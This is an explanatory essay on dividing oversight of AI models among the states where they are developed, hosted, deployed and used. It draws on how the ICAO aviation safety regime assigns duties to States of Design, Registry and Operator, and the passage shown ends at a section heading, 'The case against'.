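# Allocating AI Oversight Among the States Where AI Is Developed, Hosted, Deployed and Used

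## How aviation divides safety oversight among states

Allocating oversight of artificial intelligence among states means deciding which government should test an AI model, guard it against theft, order its faults corrected and investigate when it does harm. The question arises because one model usually involves many countries. A company in one country may build it and train it on computers in a second, a business in a third may put it into a product, and people almost everywhere may use that product. Each government has some claim to regulate the model but also some reason to hope that another already does, and no treaty yet divides the work among them.

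A treaty that did so would have to name oversight duties, meaning specific tasks that a state owes to other states, such as testing a model before release. It would also need connecting factors, which are facts that tie a company, a model or a computer to one state, so that anyone can work out which state owes the duty. Examples are the place of incorporation and the location of the data centre.

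States have had a working system for dividing oversight of civil aviation safety for decades. An airliner's designer, factory, owner and airline can be in four different countries, and its passengers can come from dozens more. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an airliner is one physical object that has to land somewhere, while anyone who holds a model's files can copy them. But aviation's rules show in unusual detail how governments can set out in writing who checks what, and some of the ways that goes wrong.

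### The Chicago Convention and ICAO

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944 and usually called the Chicago Convention, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. ICAO's governing Council adopts technical standards and publishes them as annexes to the Convention. Annex 8 covers airworthiness, meaning that an aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. *Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) contains the rules for airlines. States undertake to follow the standards, and under Article 38 of the Convention a state that cannot comply with one must notify ICAO.

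National authorities certify aircraft and airlines under national law. They examine designs, inspect factories and license pilots. ICAO does not certify aircraft or airlines itself, but it sets minimum standards for the national authorities' rules.

ICAO once tried to bind states to more detailed standards than it does now. The first Annex 8, in 1949, provided for ICAO's own categories of aircraft, but states could not agree on the performance standards, and the Council dropped the categories in 1956. It then published detailed examples of the safety level it had in mind, and treated a national code that fell appreciably below an example as a breach. New examples came slowly, and by 1970 most of the existing ones still dated from 1957 and fitted only the aircraft types flying then. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission blamed the slow progress mainly on the examples being binding, and in 1972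 the Council replaced them with non-binding guidance. The binding part of Annex 8 now consists of broad objectives, and each state must write a detailed code that meets them or adopt another state's code.

That history is a fairly discouraging precedent for writing test scores or computing thresholds into an AI treaty, since AI models change much faster than airframes.

### One airliner and four states

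A company in Brazil might design an airliner that a plant in Mexico assembles. A leasing firm might then register it in Singapore and rent it to an airline whose main office is in Kenya.

Brazil is the State of Design because it has jurisdiction over the company responsible for the design. The company must produce drawings, specifications and test evidence, and Brazil's authority decides which inspections, ground tests and flight tests it needs to see. If the authority is satisfied with the evidence, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design but not any individual aircraft. Annex 8 also requires Brazil to withhold approval if it knows or suspects that the aircraft has a dangerous feature that the written requirements do not guard against. A regulator therefore cannot defend a bad approval by showing that the design met every written requirement.

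Mexico, where the company responsible for final assembly is based, is the State of Manufacture. It approves production after inspecting the plant and checking that the manufacturer has a quality system that can catch defects. It must ensure that each aircraft, including parts from subcontractors, is airworthy when it leaves the factory. Because Brazil and Mexico are different states, they must also have an agreement that gives the factory access to the approved design data and sets out each state's responsibilities. If Brazil revokes the type certificate, the production approval must end too.

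Singapore is the State of Registry. Article 17 of the Convention gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it, and Article 18 rules out valid registration in two states at once. Singapore issues this particular aircraft with a certificate of airworthiness, or accepts one from another state as equivalent to its own. It must then ensure that the aircraft stays airworthy, through periodic inspections or an equivalent system it has approved. If the aircraft later moves to another register, the new State of Registry may treat Singapore's certificate as sufficient evidence, in whole or in part, but must issue or validate a certificate itself.

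Kenya is the State of the Operator because the airline has its principal place of business there. Kenya issues the airline's air operator certificate, which ICAO defines in Annex 6 as authority to carry out specified commercial air transport operations. It then supervises how the airline runs its flights and trains its crews.

| State | Connecting factor | Main duties | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
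| State of Design | Jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the type design | Approve the design and issue the type certificate; send out mandatory safety information; ensure that a system exists to act on fault reports | Annex 8, Part II, chapters 1 and 4 |
| State of Manufacture | Jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly | Approve production; ensure that each aircraft is airworthy on release | Annex 8, Part II, chapter 2 |
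| State of Registry | Entry of the aircraft on the state's register | Issue or validate the certificate of airworthiness; oversee the aircraft's condition for as long as it stays on the register; issue or validate crew licences | Convention, Articles 17, 31 and 32; Annex 8, Part II, chapters 3 and 4 |
| State of the Operator | The airline's principal place of business | Issue the air operator certificate; supervise flight operations and crew competence | Annex 6, Part I |

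The responsibilities in these rows overlap. For example, pilots use a list of the equipment that may be out of order at take-off. The design company prepares a master list, which Brazil approves. The airline then draws up its own list, which must be no more lenient than the master, and Kenya approves it. The airline's list must also meet Singapore's airworthiness requirements, as ICAO (2005) pointed out in a study of how economic liberalisation affects aviation safety. All three governments therefore have a say in whether the aircraft may leave with a broken instrument. Singapore and Kenya also share oversight of the pilots. Singapore must issue or validate their licences, and Kenya must make sure they remain competent.

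This division also developed piecemeal. The 1944 Convention made the State of Registry responsible for airworthiness and crew licences, presumably because drafters expected the registering state and the airline's home state to be the same. ICAO noted that the Convention recognises the role of the State of the Operator only in Article 83 bis, a later addition that lets states transfer certain duties by agreement. Annex 8 did not define the State of Design until 1994, and the standards on type certificates have applied only since 2004, although the certificates were already widely used.

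ICAO is still adding roles for states. Since November 2022, Annex 8 has included standards for the state with jurisdiction over whoever designs a modification or repair, when that is not the original design company. The nearest AI equivalent to such a designer would be a firm that retrains another firm's model. Standards applicable from 26 November 2026 extend Annex 8 to remotely piloted aircraft and the stations from which pilots control them, and allow a station to have its own State of Design.

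### How faults and corrections travel

A type certificate is based on what engineers know before the aircraft enters service, but some faults appear only after years of flying. Annex 8 therefore requires the State of Design and the States of Registry to send information to each other.

When Singapore first registers an aircraft of the type, it notifies Brazil, so that Brazil knows where to send warnings. If Brazil later finds that some action is necessary for safety, it must send the details to every state that has notified it and to any other state that asks. These details, known in the rules as mandatory continuing airworthiness information, may require an inspection, a replacement part, a modification or a new limit on how pilots fly the aircraft. Brazil usually issues them as an airworthiness directive, a legal order that specifies the aircraft concerned and the work to be done.

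Singapore must then either adopt Brazil's information directly or assess it and take appropriate action. Under the second option, Singapore can use some judgement of its own but cannot ignore the information.

For aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, Singapore must ensure that a system exists for sending back reports of faults, malfunctions and defects that might affect airworthiness. These reports go to the design company rather than to Brazil's government. Brazil must ensure that there is a system for receiving them, deciding whether and when to act, developing a remedy and distributing it. If Singapore orders a correction on its own initiative, it must also send it to Brazil, and the correction can then reach other countries that have the same type of aircraft.

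In *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), a working paper submitted to the ICAO assembly, Brazil observed that airlines and States of Registry also depend on manuals, service bulletins and other documents that the manufacturer publishes. Many States of Registry make compliance with those documents compulsory. Yet the State of Design has no duty under Annex 8 to supply them, and the manufacturer provides them on commercial terms, subject to the laws and politics of the countries in its supply chain. Brazil asked for clearer guidance on where the State of Design's duty ends. Brazil has a large aircraft industry and so an interest in keeping that duty narrow, but it seems right that a state can make a foreign company's document compulsory without having any right to keep receiving it. The same could easily happen with the technical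 documentation of an AI model.

The loop also needs someone to analyse the faults, and nobody may be left to do so if the design company gives up its certificate or goes out of business. For such cases, Annex 8 requires the State of Design to have a procedure for revoking the certificate, which includes warning all the other states and consulting the States of Registry about what extra requirements the aircraft will need. Unless immediate safety is at stake, it must give ample notice. After revocation, the aircraft counts as an "orphan" that no longer meets the Annex 8 standards, and each State of Registry takes on ultimate responsibility for the orphans on its register. If the certificate is only suspended, the State of Design must immediately announce the suspension and its cause, and must keep performing its continuing duties while the suspension lasts.

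### What a foreign state must accept and what it may check

When the Kenyan airline flies its Singapore-registered aircraft to India, India must recognise Singapore's certificate of airworthiness under Article 33 of the Convention, provided that Singapore's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. This means India accepts the certificate without repeating Singapore's checks. International air travel would hardly work if every country on a route could insist on its own inspection programme.

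In 2000 the Air Navigation Commission concluded that Article 33 does not cover type certificates, because the rules on them fall outside the minimum standards on which recognition rests. When Singapore first considers the Brazilian design, it may therefore validate Brazil's approval after its own checks, or issue a separate type certificate if it has satisfactory evidence. Annex 8 defines satisfactory evidence as whatever documents or activities a state accepts as sufficient, which could range from reading Brazil's file to repeating Brazil's tests. This latitude mattered after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. India, which the aircraft only visits, gets no comparable opportunity to examine the design.

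Article 16 allows India's officials to search the aircraft on landing or departure, without unreasonable delay, and inspect the certificates and crew licences that it must carry. ICAO acknowledged that this may reveal little. A valid certificate does not prove that the aircraft is airworthy today, because a malfunction makes the aircraft unfit to fly without cancelling the certificate. At the time of the study, aircraft did not have to carry a copy of the airline's operator certificate, so an inspector might struggle to establish which state supervised the operation.

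India has a stronger power if the aircraft is damaged, or found to be damaged, on Indian soil. It may then stop the aircraft from leaving, provided it immediately gives Singapore the details. If Singapore considers the aircraft airworthy, India must let it go. If not, Singapore must ground it, though in exceptional circumstances it may permit a flight without paying passengers or cargo to a place where the aircraft can be repaired. Singapore must consider any restrictions India proposes for that flight but need not adopt them, and India must allow the flight within the limits Singapore sets. The state where the danger is physically present can thus delay the aircraft and supply information, but a government that may be thousands of kilometres away makes the final decision on airworthiness.

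All this assumes that the certifying state did its job, and ICAO's audits gave reason to doubt that. ICAO audited 181 states between March 1999 and July 2004 and found that many did not meet requirements for licensing, operations or airworthiness. It reported that auditors often found significant deficiencies still uncorrected when they returned. The figures are old and the study does not break them down by severity, so they cannot show how many unsafe aircraft were flying with valid certificates. They do show that a state can formally hold a duty for years without the means to perform it.

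A small country may never have enough engineers to oversee a large jet. According to ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014), such a state should get another state to help with the detailed work, borrow qualified inspectors, or join other states in a multinational agency, with an agreement that spells out who performs which function, rather than relax its rules. The current edition of ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2025) still gives guidance on setting up a national inspectorate. Outside help is a form of delegation, because someone else does the work while the original state remains responsible. ICAO likewise held that states may entrust tasks to regional bodies but keep their responsibilities under the Convention.

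Some governments have responded by checking foreign airlines more closely. European states run a joint programme that assesses foreign carriers flying into Europe, and some states require a similar level of safety from any foreign airline that sells seats jointly with one of their own. ICAO amended Annex 6 in 2008 to strengthen oversight of foreign operators. States still recognise one another's certificates and licences, but with more checks than the text of Article 33 alone would suggest.

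### Where the division blurs

The four-state scheme is simplest when one country fills several of the roles. By the early 2000s, leasing, mergers and outsourcing had made that less common, and a world conference on air transport asked ICAO to clarify which state or states were responsible for safety oversight. The 2005 study, part of ICAO's response, distinguishes two problems. A boom in air traffic within one country can overwhelm the regulator, although it is clear which regulator is responsible. When an operation spreads over several countries, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for overseeing it.

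Foreign-registered aircraft were the main example. An airline that leases aircraft from several countries might have several States of Registry, each overseeing part of its fleet under its own requirements. An aircraft can also be leased more than once. ICAO described an aircraft registered in state A, leased without crew to state B and subleased to state C, which flies it to state D. Maintenance may take place in yet another state. State A remains responsible for the aircraft's condition, even though the aircraft may rarely be there.

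The worst version is the flag of convenience, a term from shipping, where owners in one country register their vessels in another. The ICAO study distinguished owners who choose a foreign register for tax reasons from owners who choose one because its government exercises little or no oversight. When the motive is tax, the states concerned can often fix the problem by agreeing who will inspect the aircraft. The study called the owners seeking weak oversight a major safety problem. An agreement would not solve that problem, because a government that attracts business by doing few checks has little reason to hand its duties to a stricter one.

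The weakness of using registration to assign oversight is that owners can choose where to register their aircraft. Registration appeals to treaty drafters because it is easy to verify and an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. An AI rule that based a duty on a fact as easy to change as a company's place of incorporation would run the same risk, though this is an inference from aviation that the study did not consider.

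Other arrangements blur responsibility even when nobody is trying to escape it. Under codesharing, one airline sells seats under its own flight number on an aircraft that another airline flies. The airline flying the aircraft is responsible, whatever name appears on the ticket or the tail. Responsibility is harder to assign after a merger. Two merging airlines from different countries may keep both head offices, but the merged airline can have only one State of the Operator, so somebody has to decide which office is the principal one. Some states had also received applications for an operator certificate from companies that were little more than a corporate skeleton, with foreign firms supplying the aircraft, the crews and most of the operational work. A regulator can summon the managers of such a company but has little control over the people who fly the aircraft.

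Several of these features together create what ICAO called a "cascade of States", each with a share of responsibility for one operation. The study proposed that every aircraft operation have "a clear point of contact" for oversight, in one identified state or an authority acting for it. It also suggested that aircraft carry a certified copy of the operator certificate, and that a standard limit each aircraft to one such certificate at a time. ICAO adopted the suggestion about carrying a copy in an amendment to Annex 6 that has applied since November 2006, so an inspector in Delhi can now see from the document that Kenya supervises the airline.

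A point of contact solves only part of the problem. Kenya can handle inquiries, but Singapore still has to make sure that the aircraft is airworthy, and the remedy doesn't require it to be competent at that. The study judged the existing rules on state responsibility "generally adequate" and put more of the blame on poor implementation. Its findings warrant some caution because ICAO's secretariat was reviewing ICAO's own rules, mostly by comparing documents and consulting experts by letter. The study makes a good case that responsibility can get lost between states, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because it did not count the accidents or near misses that resulted from split oversight.

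## Listing the duties of AI oversight and finding the states involved

Suppose a company in the United States trains a large AI model using 3×10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Laws commonly measure a model's scale by this total. Computers in Texas do 70% of the work and computers in Abu Dhabi do the rest. The company then runs the finished model in a data centre in Ireland, which answers users' requests. A Brazilian firm builds the model into its software, and bank customers in Kenya use that software.

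Five countries are connected to this hypothetical model. The United States is the developer's state because it has legal authority over the company that builds the model. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and Ireland are host states because the computers are on their territory. Brazil is the deployer's state because it has authority over the business that offers the software, and Kenya is a state of use. Before a treaty can divide oversight among these countries, its drafters need to list the duties involved.

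### The duties and who can perform them

Most existing lists cover what companies owe to their own governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, sorts these duties into four groups: notifying the government before a large training run, informing it about physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. In a treaty, each would become a state's duty to make companies comply and to tell other states what they need to know. The four groups leave out most of what happens once a model is in use. In aviation, many faults come to light at the equivalent stage, when aircraft are in service. The table below adds these later stages. It is an inference from such proposals and from aviation, since no treaty contains such a list.

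| Duty | What it involves | Who can physically do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | Telling other states before a large run starts | The developer, which knows the planned total; a data centre operator may know only its own part |
| Testing | Looking for faults and dangerous abilities | Before release, the developer and anyone it lets in; after release, to some extent, any user |
| Security of the weights | Protecting the numbers that make up the trained model from theft | The developer and the operator of every data centre that holds a copy |
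| Checks on who rents computers | Finding out who a customer is and whether it is training a large model | The data centre operator or cloud company |
| Release decision | Allowing, delaying or refusing release | Whoever controls the weights |
| Monitoring | Watching for faults and misuse in service | The company that runs the model, for requests; the deployer, for its own product; people in the state of use, for harm |
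| Correction | Changing, restricting or withdrawing the model | The developer can change it, the deployer can remove it from a product, and the data centre operator can switch it off |
| Incident investigation | Establishing what went wrong | Several bodies together, because each holds part of the evidence |
| Remedy | Compensating people and making companies put things right | Courts and regulators that can reach the responsible company or its assets |

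Testing a model takes access as well as skill. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, noted that some tests require only entering questions and reading the answers, while others require knowledge of the model's internals or of the environment in which the company trained it. A Kenyan regulator could therefore test the Brazilian software much as a customer would, including in Swahili, but it could not examine the weights unless the American company let it.

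The American company cannot test for everything. A firm can fine-tune a general-purpose model, or partly retrain it for a particular job, without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer may not know what the job is. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) highlights this split and argues that regulators should target uses and impacts, because the properties they can easily measure in the model itself, such as its size, are often poor guides to the harm it might do in a particular use. That is a good reason to give Brazil and Kenya duties of their own, but a weaker reason to leave the developer's state without any, since a thief can steal the weights before any bank has installed the software.

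Correction can be much easier than in aviation. If nobody else has the weights, the American company can replace the model in Ireland overnight, and every Kenyan customer then gets the new version. But if the company has published the weights, people can keep running old copies on their own computers, and no government can recall them all. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) pointed out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running such a model for large numbers of users still takes specialised computers, typically in large clusters, and that governments can intervene there.

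### Which states may make rules

International law already has principles on which state may regulate what. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens in its territory, so the United Arab Emirates may set rules for the data centre in Abu Dhabi even though its customer is American. The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its people and companies abroad, so the United States may regulate the company's conduct in Abu Dhabi and Ireland.

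According to the International Law Commission's *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), part of the UN body's yearbook for 2006, states traditionally limited their jurisdiction to people, property and acts within their territory, and exercised it over their nationals abroad only in fairly exceptional situations. Claims of jurisdiction over events abroad have since become increasingly common, partly because more people cross borders and there are more multinational companies.

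The effects principle goes further and lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts developed it in competition law, notably in a 1945 case about a foreign aluminium cartel, and other governments objected to it for decades. Under this principle, Kenya could make rules for the American company if the model harmed Kenyan bank customers, even though nobody trained or ran the model in Kenya. States also claim jurisdiction on other grounds, such as the victim's nationality, which *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) covers as the passive personality principle.

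These principles overlap, and they permit states to regulate without requiring them to. All five governments in the example could probably find a lawful basis for regulating some part of the model's life, but the principles would also allow all five to do nothing. An allocation treaty would therefore have to add an obligation to act.

A state's right to make rules also extends further than its right to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. Kenya might write security requirements for the Irish data centre, but it could not send inspectors there without Ireland's consent. A treaty that gave Kenya the duty to keep the weights secure would therefore be lawful but ineffective.

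### Connecting factors and how companies could game them

A regulator needs a test that it can apply to the facts, not just a principle. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) listed several candidates while discussing a different problem, which country's law an AI system should follow. These include the location of the system's operations, its servers, its developer, deployer or user, and the people it affects. They also asked whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these tests. For oversight duties, developers should not choose, because they could pick whichever test leads to the most lenient government.

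| Test | Answer in the example | How a company could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | United States | Put the model into a subsidiary in another country |
| Principal place of business | United States | Spread managers and engineers over several countries, then choose which office to call the main one |
| Location of the computers | United States and United Arab Emirates for training; Ireland for service | Rent computers elsewhere, split the job or move the service |
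| Place of offer | Brazil for the model; Kenya for the software | Exclude a country in the terms of use but do little to keep its users out |
| Place of effect | Kenya, if customers there suffer harm | Difficult to change, though the company can dispute that its model caused the harm |

The place of incorporation is the easiest of these to look up. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice relied on it, together with the registered office, to decide which state could bring a claim on a company's behalf. But a company can easily change which state this points to by setting up a subsidiary in another state and assigning it the model, without moving any staff, much as a shipowner can choose where to register a ship.

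Aviation uses the principal place of business for airlines. This is harder to fake because some real activity has to take place there, although the "corporate skeleton" airlines that ICAO described show that a company can try. A drafter could tighten the test by looking at the workplace of the people who can change or withdraw the model, because a regulator would need to reach them in an emergency.

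The location of the computers is a weaker test when a company rents them, because it can pick a different country for each job, even though large data centres are hard to hide. The training sites are fixed once training is over, but the company could later move the service from Ireland to another country. An Irish duty to monitor the model would then end unless the treaty said otherwise.

Place of effect is probably the hardest test to game, since a company can't fully control where harm falls. But when training begins, nobody knows that the model will serve Kenyan bank customers, so the test cannot identify the state that should approve its release. It works much better for investigation and remedy, because by then somebody has been harmed in a known place. For a popular model, though, the places of effect could include nearly every country.

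Some laws combine several tests. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the largest AI models, covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's counterpart does not specifically mention a developer's activity within the state, DLA Piper (2025) observed.

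If the five countries in the example all copied New York's wording, the United Arab Emirates could claim authority over the model because part of its development took place there, and Ireland because the model operates there. Brazil and Kenya could each argue that the model is deployed there, and the United States would have the strongest claim. Such a broad test would cover nearly all models, but it would not settle which of the five governments should act first, or whether four of them could rely on the fifth.

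### A proposal for three licences

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulatory systems. Participating countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They also sketched three kinds of licence that national regulators would administer, as one way for countries to meet the organisation's standards.

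The model licence would apply above a certain amount of training computation, such as 10^24 FLOP. Before building such a model, the developer would give its regulator details of the training method, data and computers it planned to use. The developer or a third party would assess the risks. Regulators would have the technical means to check that the project ran on the stated computers. They would also regulate access to the model after deployment and require measures against unauthorised copying of the weights.

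The firm licence would apply to companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computation. To get it, a company would have to show that its systems were secure and document its past compliance, among other things.

The data centre licence would apply above a set capacity, which the report suggests should be 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. Operators would have to account for their chips, protect models from attack, and report customers who were training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) or using them for high-risk purposes. They could not provide computing power to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project. This rule links the three licences, because a company that evaded its own regulator would still need a data centre willing to risk losing its licence.

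Two of the licences are fairly easy to assign in the example. The United States would license the firm and the Texas data centre, and the United Arab Emirates and Ireland would license their data centres if they were large enough. The model licence is harder to assign because it covers development and deployment, which took place in at least three countries. The report refers to "domestic regulators" and, when it discusses monitoring, to the state with jurisdiction over the firm, which suggests the United States. However, the passage on licences contains no rule for a model whose developer, computers and customers are in different states.

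That passage also does not settle whether the Abu Dhabi data centre may rely on an American licence. The United Arab Emirates could recognise the licence outright or validate it after its own checks. The import rule would help somewhat, since both countries would presumably need certification before the model's products could be sold in participating markets. Certification would give some assurance that both regulators were competent, but each could still assume that the other had tested the model.

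### What a training threshold must count

Several of these duties would apply only to models above a computing threshold, so it matters a great deal what a state counts towards it. Suppose that each state counts only the computation on its own soil, against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP:

- Texas: 0.7 × 3×10^26 = 2.1×10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.
- Abu Dhabi: 0.3 × 3×10^26 = 0.9×10^26 FLOP, which is below it.

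The United States' share would meet the threshold, but the United Arab Emirates would owe no duties, although it hosted nearly a third of the training. If the company divided the work evenly among four states, each would count 0.75×10^26 FLOP, and no state's duties would apply even though the whole run was three times the threshold. Three equal shares would also avoid the duties if the law covered only training "greater than 10^26" FLOP, because each share would equal the threshold exactly.

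A lower threshold would make this harder without preventing it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation poses systemic risk. If states counted only local computation against that threshold, the company would need to split the computation into 30 equal shares.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a developer who splits a run among cloud companies to criminals who break up payments to stay below the reporting limits in money-laundering law. Splitting a run among countries would exploit the same gap.

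Whether anyone could do this in practice depends on how well distant computers can train one model together. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data and regularly combines its changes with those of the other sites. This used to require very fast connections. Kryś and colleagues reported that newer methods often reduce the necessary communication by as much as a factor of 500, which could make training possible at ordinary internet speeds.

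With data parallelism, Abu Dhabi in the example would do 30% of the computation but could hold a complete copy of the weights. A thief there could then steal the whole model, so it would make little sense to scale a host state's security duty to its share of the computation.

Companies already train models across several sites. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centres are not public. By contrast, Meta trained its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in only one or two data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An OpenAI paper on power supply, quoted in Lockwood's *multicluster training*, describes training jobs that fill most of a data centre or several data centres on the same electricity grid, which suggests that the sites are fairly close together.

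Developers have also trained models across longer distances. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved at a single site. Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google had trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) across four separate regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing links between data centres can often supply that speed.

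The clearest cases of training across national borders are much smaller. Contributors around the world lent computers to train INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls the first globally trained language model at the 10-billion-parameter scale. The computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. For *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors coordinated by the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days, mostly with consumer-grade chips and home-style internet connections. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data), that run took about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, or roughly one four-thousandth of 10^26.

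CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) also describes a test in which engineers linked chips in Quebec and Atlanta, managed by software running in Frankfurt. No leading company appears to have published details of a frontier-scale run across a national border, so the Texas and Abu Dhabi split goes somewhat beyond what is publicly documented.

It may not stay ahead for long, and developers can have innocent reasons for splitting a run, mainly the need for enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run spread over sites near 23 existing gas power plants and connected by a 4,800 km fibre network, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, see distributed training as a way for European countries to combine data centres that are individually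 too small for frontier models. They also expect it to make political agreement easier, since more countries would get a share of the infrastructure. Such a project could fall below the national threshold in every participating country without anyone intending to evade the law.

The threshold should therefore count every operation that went into the model, regardless of where the computers were or who owned them. Connecting factors can then determine which states owe which duties for the model. New York's and California's laws already count operations roughly this way. Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and, as Davis Polk explains, include the original training run and any later training or fine-tuning.

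If a firm like the Brazilian one fine-tuned the American model, a treaty that copied this formula would count the original model's computation too, so the total would be above 3×10^26 even if the fine-tuning added very little. Making the firm repeat every safety test for the original model seems unreasonable, but somebody has to check what it changed. The treaty could make the firm responsible for its modification and leave duties for the original model with the developer's state.

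Someone also has to add up the shares. The developer could report the total and the amount at each site, and each data centre operator could report its own part under a common reference number, so that regulators could compare the figures. Operators would have to report jobs well below 10^26, or the four-way split would go undetected. Trager and colleagues similarly suggested that operators' reports on frontier training could help regulators discover runs that a developer had divided among providers. Kryś and colleagues warned that detection would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information, and that developers could probably disguise the pattern of communication between sites.

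This scheme works best when one company coordinates the run. Kryś and colleagues call that distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the computers without a central coordinator. As of mid-2025, some projects were attempting decentralised training, but none had fully achieved it. If one succeeded at frontier scale, there would be no developer to report the total, and perhaps no state that could be identified as the developer's.

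Even a perfect count of training computation is a limited measure of danger. *Beyond Training* describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier-level abilities below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers questions. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds help identify models that may be highly capable, but that they do not govern what happens after training. A sensible treaty might use the threshold to trigger notice and testing, but also apply the duties to correct faults and investigate incidents to smaller models.

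### Where the match with aviation fails

Some of aviation's roles carry over reasonably well to AI. The developer's state resembles the State of Design, because both have authority over the people who understand the product and can fix it. The deployer's state resembles the State of the Operator, though less closely, because an airline physically controls its aircraft, while the Brazilian firm may only be sending requests to a model that another company runs in Ireland.

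The State of Manufacture has no good counterpart in AI. An aircraft factory can introduce a new defect into each airframe, whereas training produces the weights once, and anyone who holds them can then make an exact copy at almost no cost. Inspecting each copy would therefore be pointless, but knowing who has them is important for security.

Host states have no counterpart in aviation's four-state scheme, which gives no role to the country where an aircraft designer keeps its computers. In AI, the computers matter because training and serving models at large scale depend on them, and because the host government can inspect them or turn them off.

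The biggest gap is the State of Registry, because AI models have no nationality and no equivalent register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments create registers for frontier models. Developers would have to register each model before deployment and confirm or update its entry twice a year. The entry would give the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, the security of its key components and the results of any tests. Businesses that used a model would have to check that it was registered, and developers that failed to comply would face fines based on their turnover.

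In the example, the Brazilian firm would look up the American model before building software on it, and the entry would give Kenya the name of a responsible company. But McKernon and colleagues proposed registration without a licence or any mandatory safety standard, so an entry would be much weaker evidence of safety than a certificate of airworthiness. Registration before deployment would also come too late to give notice of training, unless the treaty required a preliminary entry.

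They wanted the registers to be national but interoperable. Unlike an aircraft, a model could safely be on several countries' registers at once, if the entries shared an identifier and the treaty assigned duties based on something other than registration. If registration decided which state was responsible, companies could shop for a lenient register, as some aircraft owners have done.

A regulator could use a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as its identifier, but this would recognise only exact copies, because changing even one number would produce a different fingerprint. The register would therefore need a rule on how much retraining makes a new model. If the weights became public, the register could still show who built the original, but not how many copies existed or which countries they were in.

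## Assigning approval of the model to the developer's state

The simplest way to apply aviation's division of duties to AI is to treat the developer's state as the State of Design. For the American model served from Ireland and used by Kenyan bank customers, the US government would test the model, approve or refuse its release, and order the company to correct faults that appeared later. Ireland, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates would then recognise the American approval or validate it after some checks of their own.

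### The case for the developer's state

The developer's state can reach the people who know most about the model. If the developer is American, for example, American officials can interview its engineers, demand training records and unpublished test results, and examine the weights without asking another government's permission. If the company refuses, American courts can fine it or order it to stop. A Kenyan regulator could demand the same documents, but it would have trouble getting them from a company with no staff or property in Kenya.

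The same is true of corrections. While the company keeps the weights to itself, nobody else can retrain the model. A foreign government can threaten to close its market, which might work for the European Union but probably not for Kenya.

A single approval would also avoid repeated testing. If fifty countries each demanded a full set of tests, the company would spend months answering similar questions, and few countries could find enough qualified examiners. Trager and colleagues pointed to the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose certification systems forbid participating countries from duplicating tests, partly to stop them from using the process for political ends. But if every country relies on the same tests, any danger the testers miss will reach all of them.

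Trager and colleagues also argued that this arrangement would leak fewer secrets, because each government would inspect its own companies. A thorough inspection can reveal algorithms, data preparation methods and other details useful to a rival, and some states are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two of the co-authors worked at Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in keeping foreign inspectors out, but the argument still seems right. It is hard to imagine the United States letting Chinese officials examine an American company's most advanced model, or China allowing the reverse.

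Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the results. A regulator can report that a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon without explaining how the company trained it. Some safety standards are harder to share, because setting them well may require knowing the latest techniques. Trager and colleagues suggested that a state could recommend such a standard without giving the technical reasons, though they expected this to persuade fewer governments.

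### The case against

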